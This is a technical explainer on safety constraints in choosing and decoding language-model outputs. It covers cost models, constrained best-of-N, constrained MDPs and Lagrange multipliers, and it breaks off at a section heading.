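# Safety constraints on the selection and decoding of AI outputs

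## What it means to constrain the choice and not only the reward

A safety constraint on an AI system's output is a limit on measured harm that applies however good the output is in other ways. More commonly, a system combines safety and helpfulness into a single score and maximizes it, so enough helpfulness can make up for some harm. With a constraint, no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm above the limit. Most of the methods come from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a simulated robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping some measured cost under a limit. In recent years researchers have applied the same ideas to large language models, both in training and when a finished model answers a prompt.

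A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. This procedure is called decoding. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

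$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the unmodified language model that generates the candidate answers, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written before step $t$. Because every step involves chance, the same prompt can give a different answer on each run. Selection is possible because these answers differ in how good and how harmful they are.

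### Scores learned from human comparisons

To select, one needs a score. A reward model is a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good or helpful the answer is. It learns from comparisons: people look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the network until its scores reproduce those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests:

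$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer with a reward of 9 should then beat one with a reward of 7 in about 88% of comparisons.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training assistants to human preferences, uses a reward model. Developers first train the language model on good sample answers, then fit the reward model, then train the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. If one reward model has to cover both helpfulness and safety, the annotators make the trade-off in each comparison, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much of one they traded for the other.

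For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Juntao Dai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. Both models return a single number, but a higher number from the cost model means more harm.

Comparisons alone are not enough to set a limit on cost. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the fit. The data can therefore show that one answer is more harmful than another, but not whether either is harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and added a training term that in effect compares every answer with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. Unsafe answers should then score above zero and safe ones below. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback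 via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces a training method, *rectified policy optimization*, that adopts this zero point and defines an answer as safe if and only if its cost is at most 0. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Dai and colleagues' method to models that handle images as well as text, and uses a coefficient to set how heavily the safety labels count in training the cost model.

A safety filter is a learned classifier with a threshold, and it only accepts or rejects an output. Any cost model becomes a filter once somebody sets a safety limit, the highest cost allowed. Ready-made filters also exist. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, and accepts an answer only if its safety score is at least 0.95. The paper's formal set-up distinguishes two sets of answers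 that are easy to confuse. The feasible set, a term from constrained optimization, contains the answers that meet the true safety criterion, which the system cannot evaluate directly. The passing set contains the answers that the filter accepts. The paper calls these answers "proxy-feasible" because the filter only stands in for true safety. If the filter were perfect, the two sets would be the same.

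### A penalty and a limit compared

The simplest way to use a reward model without retraining anything is best-of-N: draw N complete answers from the reference model, score each one and return the answer with the highest reward. Constrained best-of-N puts one step in between. The system draws N answers, discards those that the safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer among the rest. Written with a cost model $c$ and a safety limit $d$, the rule is

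$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \,:\, c(x,y_i) \le d} r(x, y_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how a constraint differs from a penalty. A user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the system samples three answers. Answer A explains everything, including quantities (reward 9, cost 3). Answer B names the combinations to avoid and the symptoms to watch for (reward 7, cost 1). Answer C only advises reading the label (reward 5, cost 0). The safety limit on cost is 1.

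| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 9 | 7 | 5 | A |
| Reward minus 0.5 × cost | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 | A |
| Reward minus 1.5 × cost | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | B |
| Reward minus 3 × cost | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Filter at cost 1, then reward | rejected | 7 | 5 | B |

A penalty finds B if its weight is between 1 and 2. With a lower weight, the system returns an answer over the limit, and with a higher weight, it gives up helpfulness that the limit would have allowed. The developer cannot work out this range from the safety rule "cost at most 1", because the range depends on the rewards of the available answers. Doubling all the rewards changes nobody's preferences, but it moves the range to between 2 and 4, so a weight of 1.5 now returns A. The filter still returns B, because it uses only the order of the rewards.

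One weight also has to work for every prompt. If A had a reward of 11, the weight of 1.5 that worked in the earlier example would select A, by 6.5 to 5.5. A high enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, but an answer that exceeds a limit is excluded whatever its reward. This matters when the search is wide, because more draws make an answer with an unusually high reward more likely. Chittepu and colleagues complain that practitioners mostly set such trade-offs by hand. They instead compute the weight from the limit, as a Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of cost that turns a constrained problem into one combined score.

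The filter's limit is also tuned. Raising it to 3 would make the filter return A, and lowering it to 0 would make it return C. But the limit sets how much harm is acceptable, which people can debate without knowing how the reward model spaces its scores. A fairer complaint is that the filter ignores differences in harm among the answers it permits. If there were a fourth answer with a reward of 6.9 and a cost of 0, the filter would still return B, though most people would prefer the fourth. A penalty handles that case better. The two can also be combined, with a limit to exclude the worst answers and a modest penalty to rank the rest.

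### Limits on the average and limits on every answer

"Cost at most 1" can mean two quite different things. An average constraint puts the limit on expected cost over all prompts and answers, while a per-answer constraint requires every single answer to meet it:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d \qquad \text{or} \qquad P[\,c(x,y) \le d\,] = 1.$$

The filter in the example enforces the second kind of constraint, but only on the measured cost. Suppose the system also receives two harmless prompts and answers both at a cost of 0. If it returns A to the question about cleaners, its average cost over the three prompts is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. This satisfies the average constraint exactly, even though A is the most harmful answer available.

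*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of the same effect over time. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If only *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the optimal policy in the paper's comparison goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of damage per episode, but the 5/6 probability implies that about a third of episodes under the second policy end above 5 and more than one in eight end above 10. The paper's histograms of damage per episode show this wide spread, and it concludes that a policy can be optimal under an expected limit and still perform very poorly on safety when deployed.

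*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the strict version as a limit that the accumulated cost of a whole episode must meet with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a limit that applies at every step, such as a maximum drug dose that no administration may exceed. It explains that people settle for limits on averages because a limit at every step is much harder to handle, since the agent has to stay inside the safe region regardless of randomness. It adds that engineers often enforce per-step limits with an external mechanism such as a safety filter.

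For language models, the case for the per-answer reading seems strong. A person who receives dangerous instructions gains nothing from the thousand harmless answers that other people received. Still, developers can estimate an average from a sample and write it into a training objective, and limiting the average may be enough for mild harms such as rudeness.

### The constrained Markov decision process

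The formal model behind most of this work is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out at length in a book of 1999. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit the framework to him and brought it to deep learning. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, a distribution over starting states and a reward for each transition. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards along the way, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

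$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the transition at step $t$. A CMDP adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$, each with its own limit $d_i$. The expected discounted cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with $C_i$ in place of $R$. The problem is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

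A standard CMDP limits expected costs, so its constraints hold on average. Linear programming finds the optimal policy for a small problem with known transition probabilities. That method is infeasible for a neural network controlling a robot, so Achiam and colleagues designed an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Each step raises the estimated reward while keeping each estimated cost under its limit. They proved a bound on how far one step can exceed a limit, and tested a practical approximation of the algorithm on simulated robot locomotion.

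Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, explain how text generation fits the model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token. Reward arrives when the answer is complete. Cost represents harm and can arise at any token, so the system can flag an unsafe answer before it is finished. The limit applies to the discounted sum of these costs. A simpler model is enough for choosing among finished answers. Wachi and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the entire answer as one action, so the process ends after a single step.

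Developers can apply a constraint at three points, the earliest of which is training. *Safe RLHF* adjusts the model's weights to maximize reward, less the usual penalty for drift from the reference model, subject to a limit on expected cost. Retraining is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it whenever the application or the safety requirement changes. The trained model may also violate the limit, even though the limit was part of the training objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on *Safe RLHF* but criticizes it for offering no formal guarantee on how likely the finished model is to meet its constraint.

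A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and choose among whole answers, as constrained best-of-N does. The reward and cost models then score complete texts, which is what they were trained to do. However, the system must generate N full answers for each prompt, and it discards most of them.

The last possibility is to intervene at each token. In the token-level methods that Chittepu and colleagues describe, the decoder scores every candidate token by its log-probability under the reference model plus a weighted reward for the text so far, and samples accordingly. Such a method can steer away from unsafe text early, but it has to judge incomplete sentences. The words "mix the two in a closed room" may belong to an instruction or a warning, and the first half of the sentence does not always show which. Ji and colleagues also observe that a decoder which commits to one token at a time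 cannot recover once it has used up its safety budget, because it has kept no alternatives. They instead work in blocks, drawing several continuations of a fixed length, keeping the best few and extending those.

The analogy with robots does not extend to the source of the cost. Experiments in safe reinforcement learning usually take the cost from the simulator, which tracks the robot's position, speed and collisions, so Achiam and colleagues could treat their cost functions as given. No instrument measures the harmfulness of a paragraph, so language-model methods must learn the cost from human judgments, and any limit they impose applies to the output of a fallible cost model. An algorithm can satisfy its constraint exactly and still return a harmful answer that the cost model has wrongly scored as safe. Reward ranking may even favour such answers, a problem that Wachi and colleagues study.

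In other respects text is the easier case. A robot has to find out how its body and surroundings respond to each command, whereas appending a token always has the same effect. And a robot cannot take back a collision, while a language model can write a dangerous draft that a filter deletes before anybody reads it. (An AI agent whose tokens trigger real commands loses that second advantage.)

### When nothing passes

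A filter can reject every candidate. If a share $q$ of the reference model's answers to a prompt passes the filter, the chance that all $N$ independent draws fail is $(1-q)^N$. When $q$ is 5%, that chance is about 44% for 16 draws and roughly two in a million for 256, so drawing many candidates makes total rejection rare on most prompts. Drawing more does not help on prompts where the model almost never produces an acceptable answer.

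When no candidate satisfies the constraint, the constrained best-of-N method of Wachi and colleagues returns nothing. A product would more likely send a refusal, using a fixed message that a person has checked beforehand. The remaining option is to return the least bad candidate, which keeps the conversation going but violates the constraint. InferenceGuard, built by Ji and colleagues, has a fallback of this sort. When no continuation in a block passes, it tries again, up to a set number of rounds, and steers away from the tokens used in the failed attempts. On the last round it keeps the best-scoring continuations even if none passed, so from then on it favors staying within the limit but no longer requires it.

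Theorems tend to assume that the constraint can be met. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, require that some policy exist with an expected cost strictly below the limit. This is a mild assumption for a language model that sometimes refuses, as long as the cost model rates refusals as harmless. But it does not guarantee that a refusal will be among the N answers the system draws for one prompt.

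The choice of fallback also affects how to read published results. Wachi and colleagues do not count abstentions as safety failures, and they compute failure rates only over the prompts that received an answer. This is a sensible way to study selection, but a filter that rejected nearly everything could also have a very low failure rate, so the rate means little without the share of prompts that went unanswered.

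## Proofs about limits on average harm: the Lagrange multiplier

The theory is most developed for limits on average cost. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities that a model gives to its responses, and optimization theory has good tools for linear constraints. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) start with a limit that a neural network would have to meet for every possible response, as they point out. They then relax it to a limit on expected cost, as *Safe RLHF* and many later methods do.

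### From a limit to a price

The developer wants a model $\pi$ with a high expected reward that stays close to the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Subtracting it from the reward preserves the quality of the language and limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward model. With a coefficient $\beta > 0$ for the penalty and a safety limit $d$, the problem is

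$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ may be any probability distribution over answers, including distributions that no actual network can produce.

In a small invented example, one prompt has two possible answers, a safe one (reward 0, cost 0) and a risky one (reward 2, cost 1). The reference model gives each half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. Expected cost equals the probability of the risky answer, so the limit allows that answer at most a quarter of the time. Neither the example nor the calculations based on it come from any of the papers.

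The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + \lambda d.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary reward problem with the score $r - \lambda c$, and its solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

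Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score, and $Z_\lambda$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Chittepu and colleagues prove that nothing does better by rearranging the definition of KL divergence. For any distribution $q$ over the answers to one prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r - \lambda c] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

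Only the last term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when $q = \pi_\lambda$. Inserting this solution into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] + \lambda d.$$

This reduces a search over all possible language models to a search over one number, the multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of formula for any number of constraints, with one multiplier for each.

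In the two-answer case the risky answer has weight $e^{2-\lambda}$ against 1 for the safe answer, which gives these values:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the risky answer (= expected cost) | Expected reward | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.434 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.370 |
| 3.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.434 |

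The dual function is lowest at $\lambda = 2 + \ln 3 \approx 3.10$, exactly where the expected cost equals the limit.

### Why minimizing the dual function works

If a model meets the limit, its Lagrangian is at least as large as its objective, because the extra term $\lambda(d - \mathbb{E}[c])$ cannot be negative. $g(\lambda)$ is the largest Lagrangian that any model can reach, so it is an upper bound on the objective of every model within the limit. Minimizing $g$ gives the tightest of these bounds, and strong duality means that some model within the limit attains it. In the example, the 75/25 model has an expected reward of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.131, so its objective is 0.369, the same as the minimum of $g$.

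Strong duality holds here because the objective is concave in $\pi$, the constraint is linear and some model has average harm *strictly* below the limit (the Slater condition). Meeting the limit exactly is not enough. If the limit in the example is 0, the model that always gives the safe answer meets it, but no model goes below it. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives the risky answer some probability at every finite $\lambda$, so the search for a $\lambda$ that meets the limit never ends.

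The first two derivatives of the dual function explain the rest of the table:

$$g'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\right] \ge 0.$$

Since the second derivative cannot be negative, $g$ is convex and every local minimum is global. The same formula implies that the expected harm of $\pi_\lambda$ cannot increase as $\lambda$ increases. A higher $\lambda$ shrinks the weights of more harmful answers by a larger factor, which moves probability towards less harmful ones. The expected harm stays level only if, for each prompt, all the model's answers are equally harmful.

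If the model with $\lambda = 0$ already meets the limit, the optimal $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, expected harm equals $d$ at the optimum, and $\lambda$ measures how much helpfulness would be gained per unit of slightly relaxing the limit. In the example, relaxing the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the best achievable objective by about 0.031, which is $\lambda$ times the change in the limit.

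### Adjusting the price during training

Safe reinforcement learning usually finds the multiplier while it trains the policy, by alternating two steps. The policy step improves the model for the score $r - \lambda c$ at the current price. The multiplier step then measures the model's expected cost and corrects the price with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d)\right).$$

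The multiplier rises while the model's average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF* updates the multiplier this way and trains the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the model for harm. Huang and colleagues point out that one earlier method left this step out.

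Alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier can fail to settle, because each update responds to a situation that the other then changes. While average harm exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more cautious. The multiplier stops rising only when harm drops below the limit, and by then it is too high, so the policy becomes more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls, and harmful answers return.

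Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show the problem in a game with no language model. In its simplest form, one side adjusts $x$ to raise $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, the squared distance from the solution at $x = y = 0$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ per round, so the pair spirals outward whatever the step size. The average over all rounds can still converge, but a developer deploys the model from the last round.

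This game exaggerates the danger, because it has no KL penalty to damp the motion. Li and colleagues therefore add a toy alignment problem with two answers, a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. The limit allows the more rewarding answer a probability of at most 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference model, so the reference model is the optimum. The standard method circles it without converging. This behaviour depends heavily on the step size. A linear approximation near the optimum (a rough check, not part of the paper) suggests that the oscillations would die down with simultaneous steps smaller than about 0.24. In their language-model experiment, too, the researchers deliberately chose aggressive steps to make the standard method unstable. Oscillation is a real hazard of the alternating method, but these examples leave open whether careful tuning can avoid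 it.

### Three ways to avoid the oscillation

Huang and colleagues remove the alternation. The dual function contains only an average over answers from the *reference* model, so a developer can draw those answers once, score them and find the optimal multiplier before any training begins. Their experiments used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for this step. The developer then trains the language model only once, with a fixed combined score, which is why the researchers call the method one-shot. For training, they use the combined score to pick the better answer in each pair, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to such comparisons without reinforcement learning.

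Their slightly unusual constraint requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin, where higher scores mean safer. Comparison data determine the scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. That constant cancels when one model's average is subtracted from the other's, so the margin does not depend on where zero is set.

Huang and colleagues also analyze errors in the reward and safety models. They measure the error by drawing two answers from the reference model and comparing the estimated score difference with the true one. If the root-mean-square errors are $\varepsilon_r$ for reward and $\varepsilon_g$ for safety, the final model misses the best objective by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_r$ and the true safety margin by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_g$. This guarantee is useful for a learned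 safety measure, but it has two weaknesses. First, the theorem assumes that the truly optimal model also meets the constraint as measured by the flawed safety model, which Du and colleagues call hard to verify. Second, the error is an average over the reference model's answers. A badly misjudged answer that the reference model gives once in a million draws hardly affects that average, yet reweighting can make it common. The bound's unstated constants must account for this increase in probability, which can be exponential in the range of the scores divided by $\beta$.

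Another difficulty is that the ideal model $\pi_\lambda$ can use any distribution over answers, so the multiplier that is optimal for it may not be optimal for the network a developer trains. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore bring back the loop in a slower form. Starting from the one-shot multiplier, they train the network as fully as possible, measure its actual safety, correct the multiplier and train again. Training thoroughly at each multiplier avoids much of the interference between the two steps, but it requires repeated training.

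The proofs of Zhang and colleagues depend on a parametrization gap $\nu$, which bounds how far any distribution lies from the nearest one that the network can represent. The difference between the best value under the constraint and the minimum of the network's dual function is at most proportional to $\nu$. The average safety of the network's solution differs from that of the ideal solution by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$, so making this bound ten times tighter requires a $\nu$ a hundred times smaller. The argument that $\nu$ is small relies on the ability of large networks to approximate almost any function, but a small $\nu$ does not mean that training will find the right weights.

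The theory does not favour repeated training over the one-shot method. The paper proves a bound for each, and for multipliers of similar size the bound for repeated training is looser, with an extra term that grows when the dual function is nearly flat around its minimum. The argument for repeated training comes from the paper's experiments, in which the one-shot models tended to miss low safety targets and overshoot high ones, while the repeatedly trained models stayed closer to the target.

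Li and colleagues keep the fast alternation but use what they call optimistic updates. Each round begins with a trial step that predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading. The actual step starts from the same point as the trial step but uses information from the predicted position. Their implementation for language models changes only the multiplier update, which uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current measured gradient for the multiplier (not the dual function). The multiplier therefore stops rising sooner when the excess harm is already shrinking.

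For unrestricted distributions, the last model converges. The KL divergence from the optimal policy plus the squared error of the multipliers shrinks in proportion to $\rho^{t}$ after $t$ rounds, for some $\rho$ below 1. For real networks, the proof only guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum within the network's class of policies. The width of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each policy step and on $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability allowed for any permitted answer. This number is tiny for text. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The theorem explains why prediction stabilizes training, but it would be hard to use it to get a useful error bar for a language model.

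Du and colleagues focus on a more practical problem, the number of models a developer has to train. Methods like *Safe RLHF* need a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. Du and colleagues first train one language model on the helpfulness comparisons with DPO. That model's probabilities, relative to those of the reference model, give the differences in reward between answers, so a separate reward model is unnecessary. They then train a second language model on the harm comparisons, using the current value of the Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm updates between rounds.

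### Finding the price for a frozen model

Chittepu and colleagues use the same dual function but do not train the language model at all. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), computes a multiplier once and gives the score $r - \lambda c$ to an existing selection or decoding method. For calibration, the developer draws $K$ answers from the reference model for each of $n$ prompts and scores them with the reward and cost models. Any trial value of $\lambda$ then gives the answers to a prompt the weights

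$$w_k = \frac{e^{(r_k - \lambda c_k)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(r_j - \lambda c_j)/\beta}},$$

and the average of $\sum_k w_k c_k$ over the prompts estimates the expected cost at that price. Because this estimate can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, binary search finds the right value. Starting with an interval from 0 to some maximum $\Lambda$, the program tests the midpoint, keeps the upper half if the cost is over the limit and the lower half otherwise, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. The program never needs new answers, since it only reweights those it already has.

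A finite-sample theorem bounds the calibration error. It assumes that rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$ and costs between $-C$ and $C$, and that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use. The true multiplier $\lambda^*$ must lie strictly between 0 and $\Lambda$, and the dual function must curve upward by at least some $\mu > 0$ on the whole interval. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

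$$|\hat\lambda - \lambda^*| \le \frac{E_1 + E_2 + E_3}{\mu},$$

provided that the sum of the three errors is smaller than $\mu$ times the distance from $\lambda^*$ to the nearer end of the interval. The error $E_1 = C\sqrt{8\log((2n+2)/\delta)/n}$ comes from having only $n$ prompts, and $E_2 = \Lambda C^2/(\beta n)$ comes from a grid that the proof uses. The last error, $E_3$, comes from having only $K$ answers per prompt. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, but its leading part is

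$$\frac{C}{2\sqrt{K}}\, e^{4(R + \Lambda C)/\beta}.$$

The exponential makes the guarantee almost useless in practice. In the two-answer example, with $R = 2$, $C = 1$ and a search interval up to 4, it equals $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. The theorem would require around $10^{22}$ sampled answers per prompt before it applied, whereas Chittepu and colleagues used 20. Yet the error in the example is small even with 20 answers. At the true multiplier of 3.10, the estimated cost is about 0.26 on average instead of 0.25. So the theorem shows that the estimate approaches the right value as $n$ and $K$ grow, but not how accurate it is for a realistic sample.

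A separate risk is that the prompts in use differ from the calibration prompts. To allow for this, Chittepu and colleagues resample the calibration set many times, compute a multiplier for each resample, and use a value near the top of the range. They present this as a practical precaution and give no proof for it.

The guarantee also does not extend to token-level decoding. The ideal model $\pi_\lambda$ gives probabilities for complete answers. To sample from it one token at a time, the decoder would need

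$$\pi_\lambda(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[ e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t} \right],$$

where the expectation covers every way in which the reference model might finish the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are $10^{500}$ continuations. Practical decoders substitute a score for the unfinished text, so they sample from some other distribution, whose expected cost the calibration did not measure. Chittepu and colleagues accordingly call the multiplier a heuristic in this setting. They add, fairly, that every token-level method guided by a reward model makes the same approximation.

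### Does the multiplier carry over to best-of-N?

For whole answers, Chittepu and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the multiplier's exact expected-cost interpretation "applies directly to sequence-level samplers such as Best-of-N reranking", but the two-answer example contradicts this.

At $\lambda = 3.10$ the safe answer scores 0 and the risky one scores $2 - 3.10 = -1.10$. The reweighted model still gives the risky answer a quarter of the time, because an answer with a lower score keeps some probability. Best-of-4 always takes the highest score among its draws, so it returns the risky answer only when all four draws are risky, which has probability $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%. Its expected harm is a quarter of the limit, and its expected reward is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for the reweighted model.

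In that case the error is on the safe side, but it can also be on the unsafe side. With a limit of 0.60, the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.59. The risky answer now has the higher score (0.41 against 0), so best-of-4 returns it unless all four draws are safe.

| Draws | Expected cost, limit 0.25 ($\lambda = 3.10$) | Expected cost, limit 0.60 ($\lambda = 1.59$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
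| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 20 | about 0.000001 | almost 1 |

The match for two draws at the lower limit is a coincidence. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many draws as there were answers per prompt in calibration, because with fewer draws the selection stays closer to the reference model than the calibration assumed. This advice fits the column for the lower limit, where more draws reduce average harm, but not the other column, where more draws make the violation worse.

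The mismatch arises because best-of-N has no $\beta$. In the reweighted model, $\beta$ determines how strongly the system favours high scores, and the correct multiplier depends on it (in the first case it is $2 + \beta \ln 3$). In best-of-N, the number of draws determines this instead, but the formula for the multiplier does not contain the number of draws used at deployment. The calibration does suit a softer rule, which draws $K$ answers and picks one at random with the probabilities $w_k$, because the binary search sets the average cost of that rule equal to the limit.

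The problem should be smaller on real data than in the example with two answers to one prompt. When $\beta$ is small compared with the differences in score, the softer rule nearly always picks the top answer, as best-of-N does. Over thousands of prompts with different trade-offs, the example's sudden jump also becomes a gradual decline. This may be why, in Chittepu and colleagues' measurements, the average harm from best-of-20 was only slightly below most of the limits that mattered, though their cautious choice of multiplier also lowered it. They observed this agreement on their own models and prompts, and the dual derivation does not guarantee it elsewhere.

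A developer who wants best-of-N to meet an average limit could calibrate for best-of-N directly by simulating the selection on the stored answers and searching for the smallest multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the average harm score under the limit. Binary search still works, because raising $\lambda$ never makes best-of-N choose an answer with a higher harm score from the same set of draws.

### What an average limit permits

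Even an optimal multiplier controls only the average harm, which depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the two-answer prompt makes up half of all requests, and the other half are prompts with a harm of 0. The overall limit is still 0.25 and the risky answer is just as harmful, but the model may now give that answer to the two-answer prompt half the time, and the optimal multiplier falls from 3.10 to 2. If harmless prompts make up 80% of requests, the limit has no effect, so the multiplier is zero and the model gives the risky answer to the two-answer prompt 88% of the time. A calibration set with too many harmless prompts would lower the multiplier in the same way, and the average harm in use could then exceed the limit.

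Negative costs make the problem worse. With the zero point used in *Safe RLHF*, a very safe answer has a cost below zero, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. Xiyue Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, although one answer is unsafe. With these two costs, up to two thirds of all answers could be unsafe without violating the constraint.

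If costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average cost also limits how often high costs occur. With an average of at most 0.25, no more than one answer in twenty can have a cost of 5 or higher. Negative costs remove that guarantee because they can offset high ones. They also remove the pressure to improve, since a model that meets the limit on average is not penalized for its remaining unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues found a model whose average cost was below zero although nearly half of its answers were unsafe.

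One proposal is to replace each cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$ before averaging. Safe answers then cannot offset harmful ones, and the average can be zero only if every answer the model might give has a cost of at most 0. This turns the average constraint into a per-answer constraint, but the Slater condition no longer holds, because no model can have an average below zero when every term is at least zero. There may therefore be no finite Lagrange multiplier at which the reweighted model meets the limit.

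## Proofs about limits on every answer and every token

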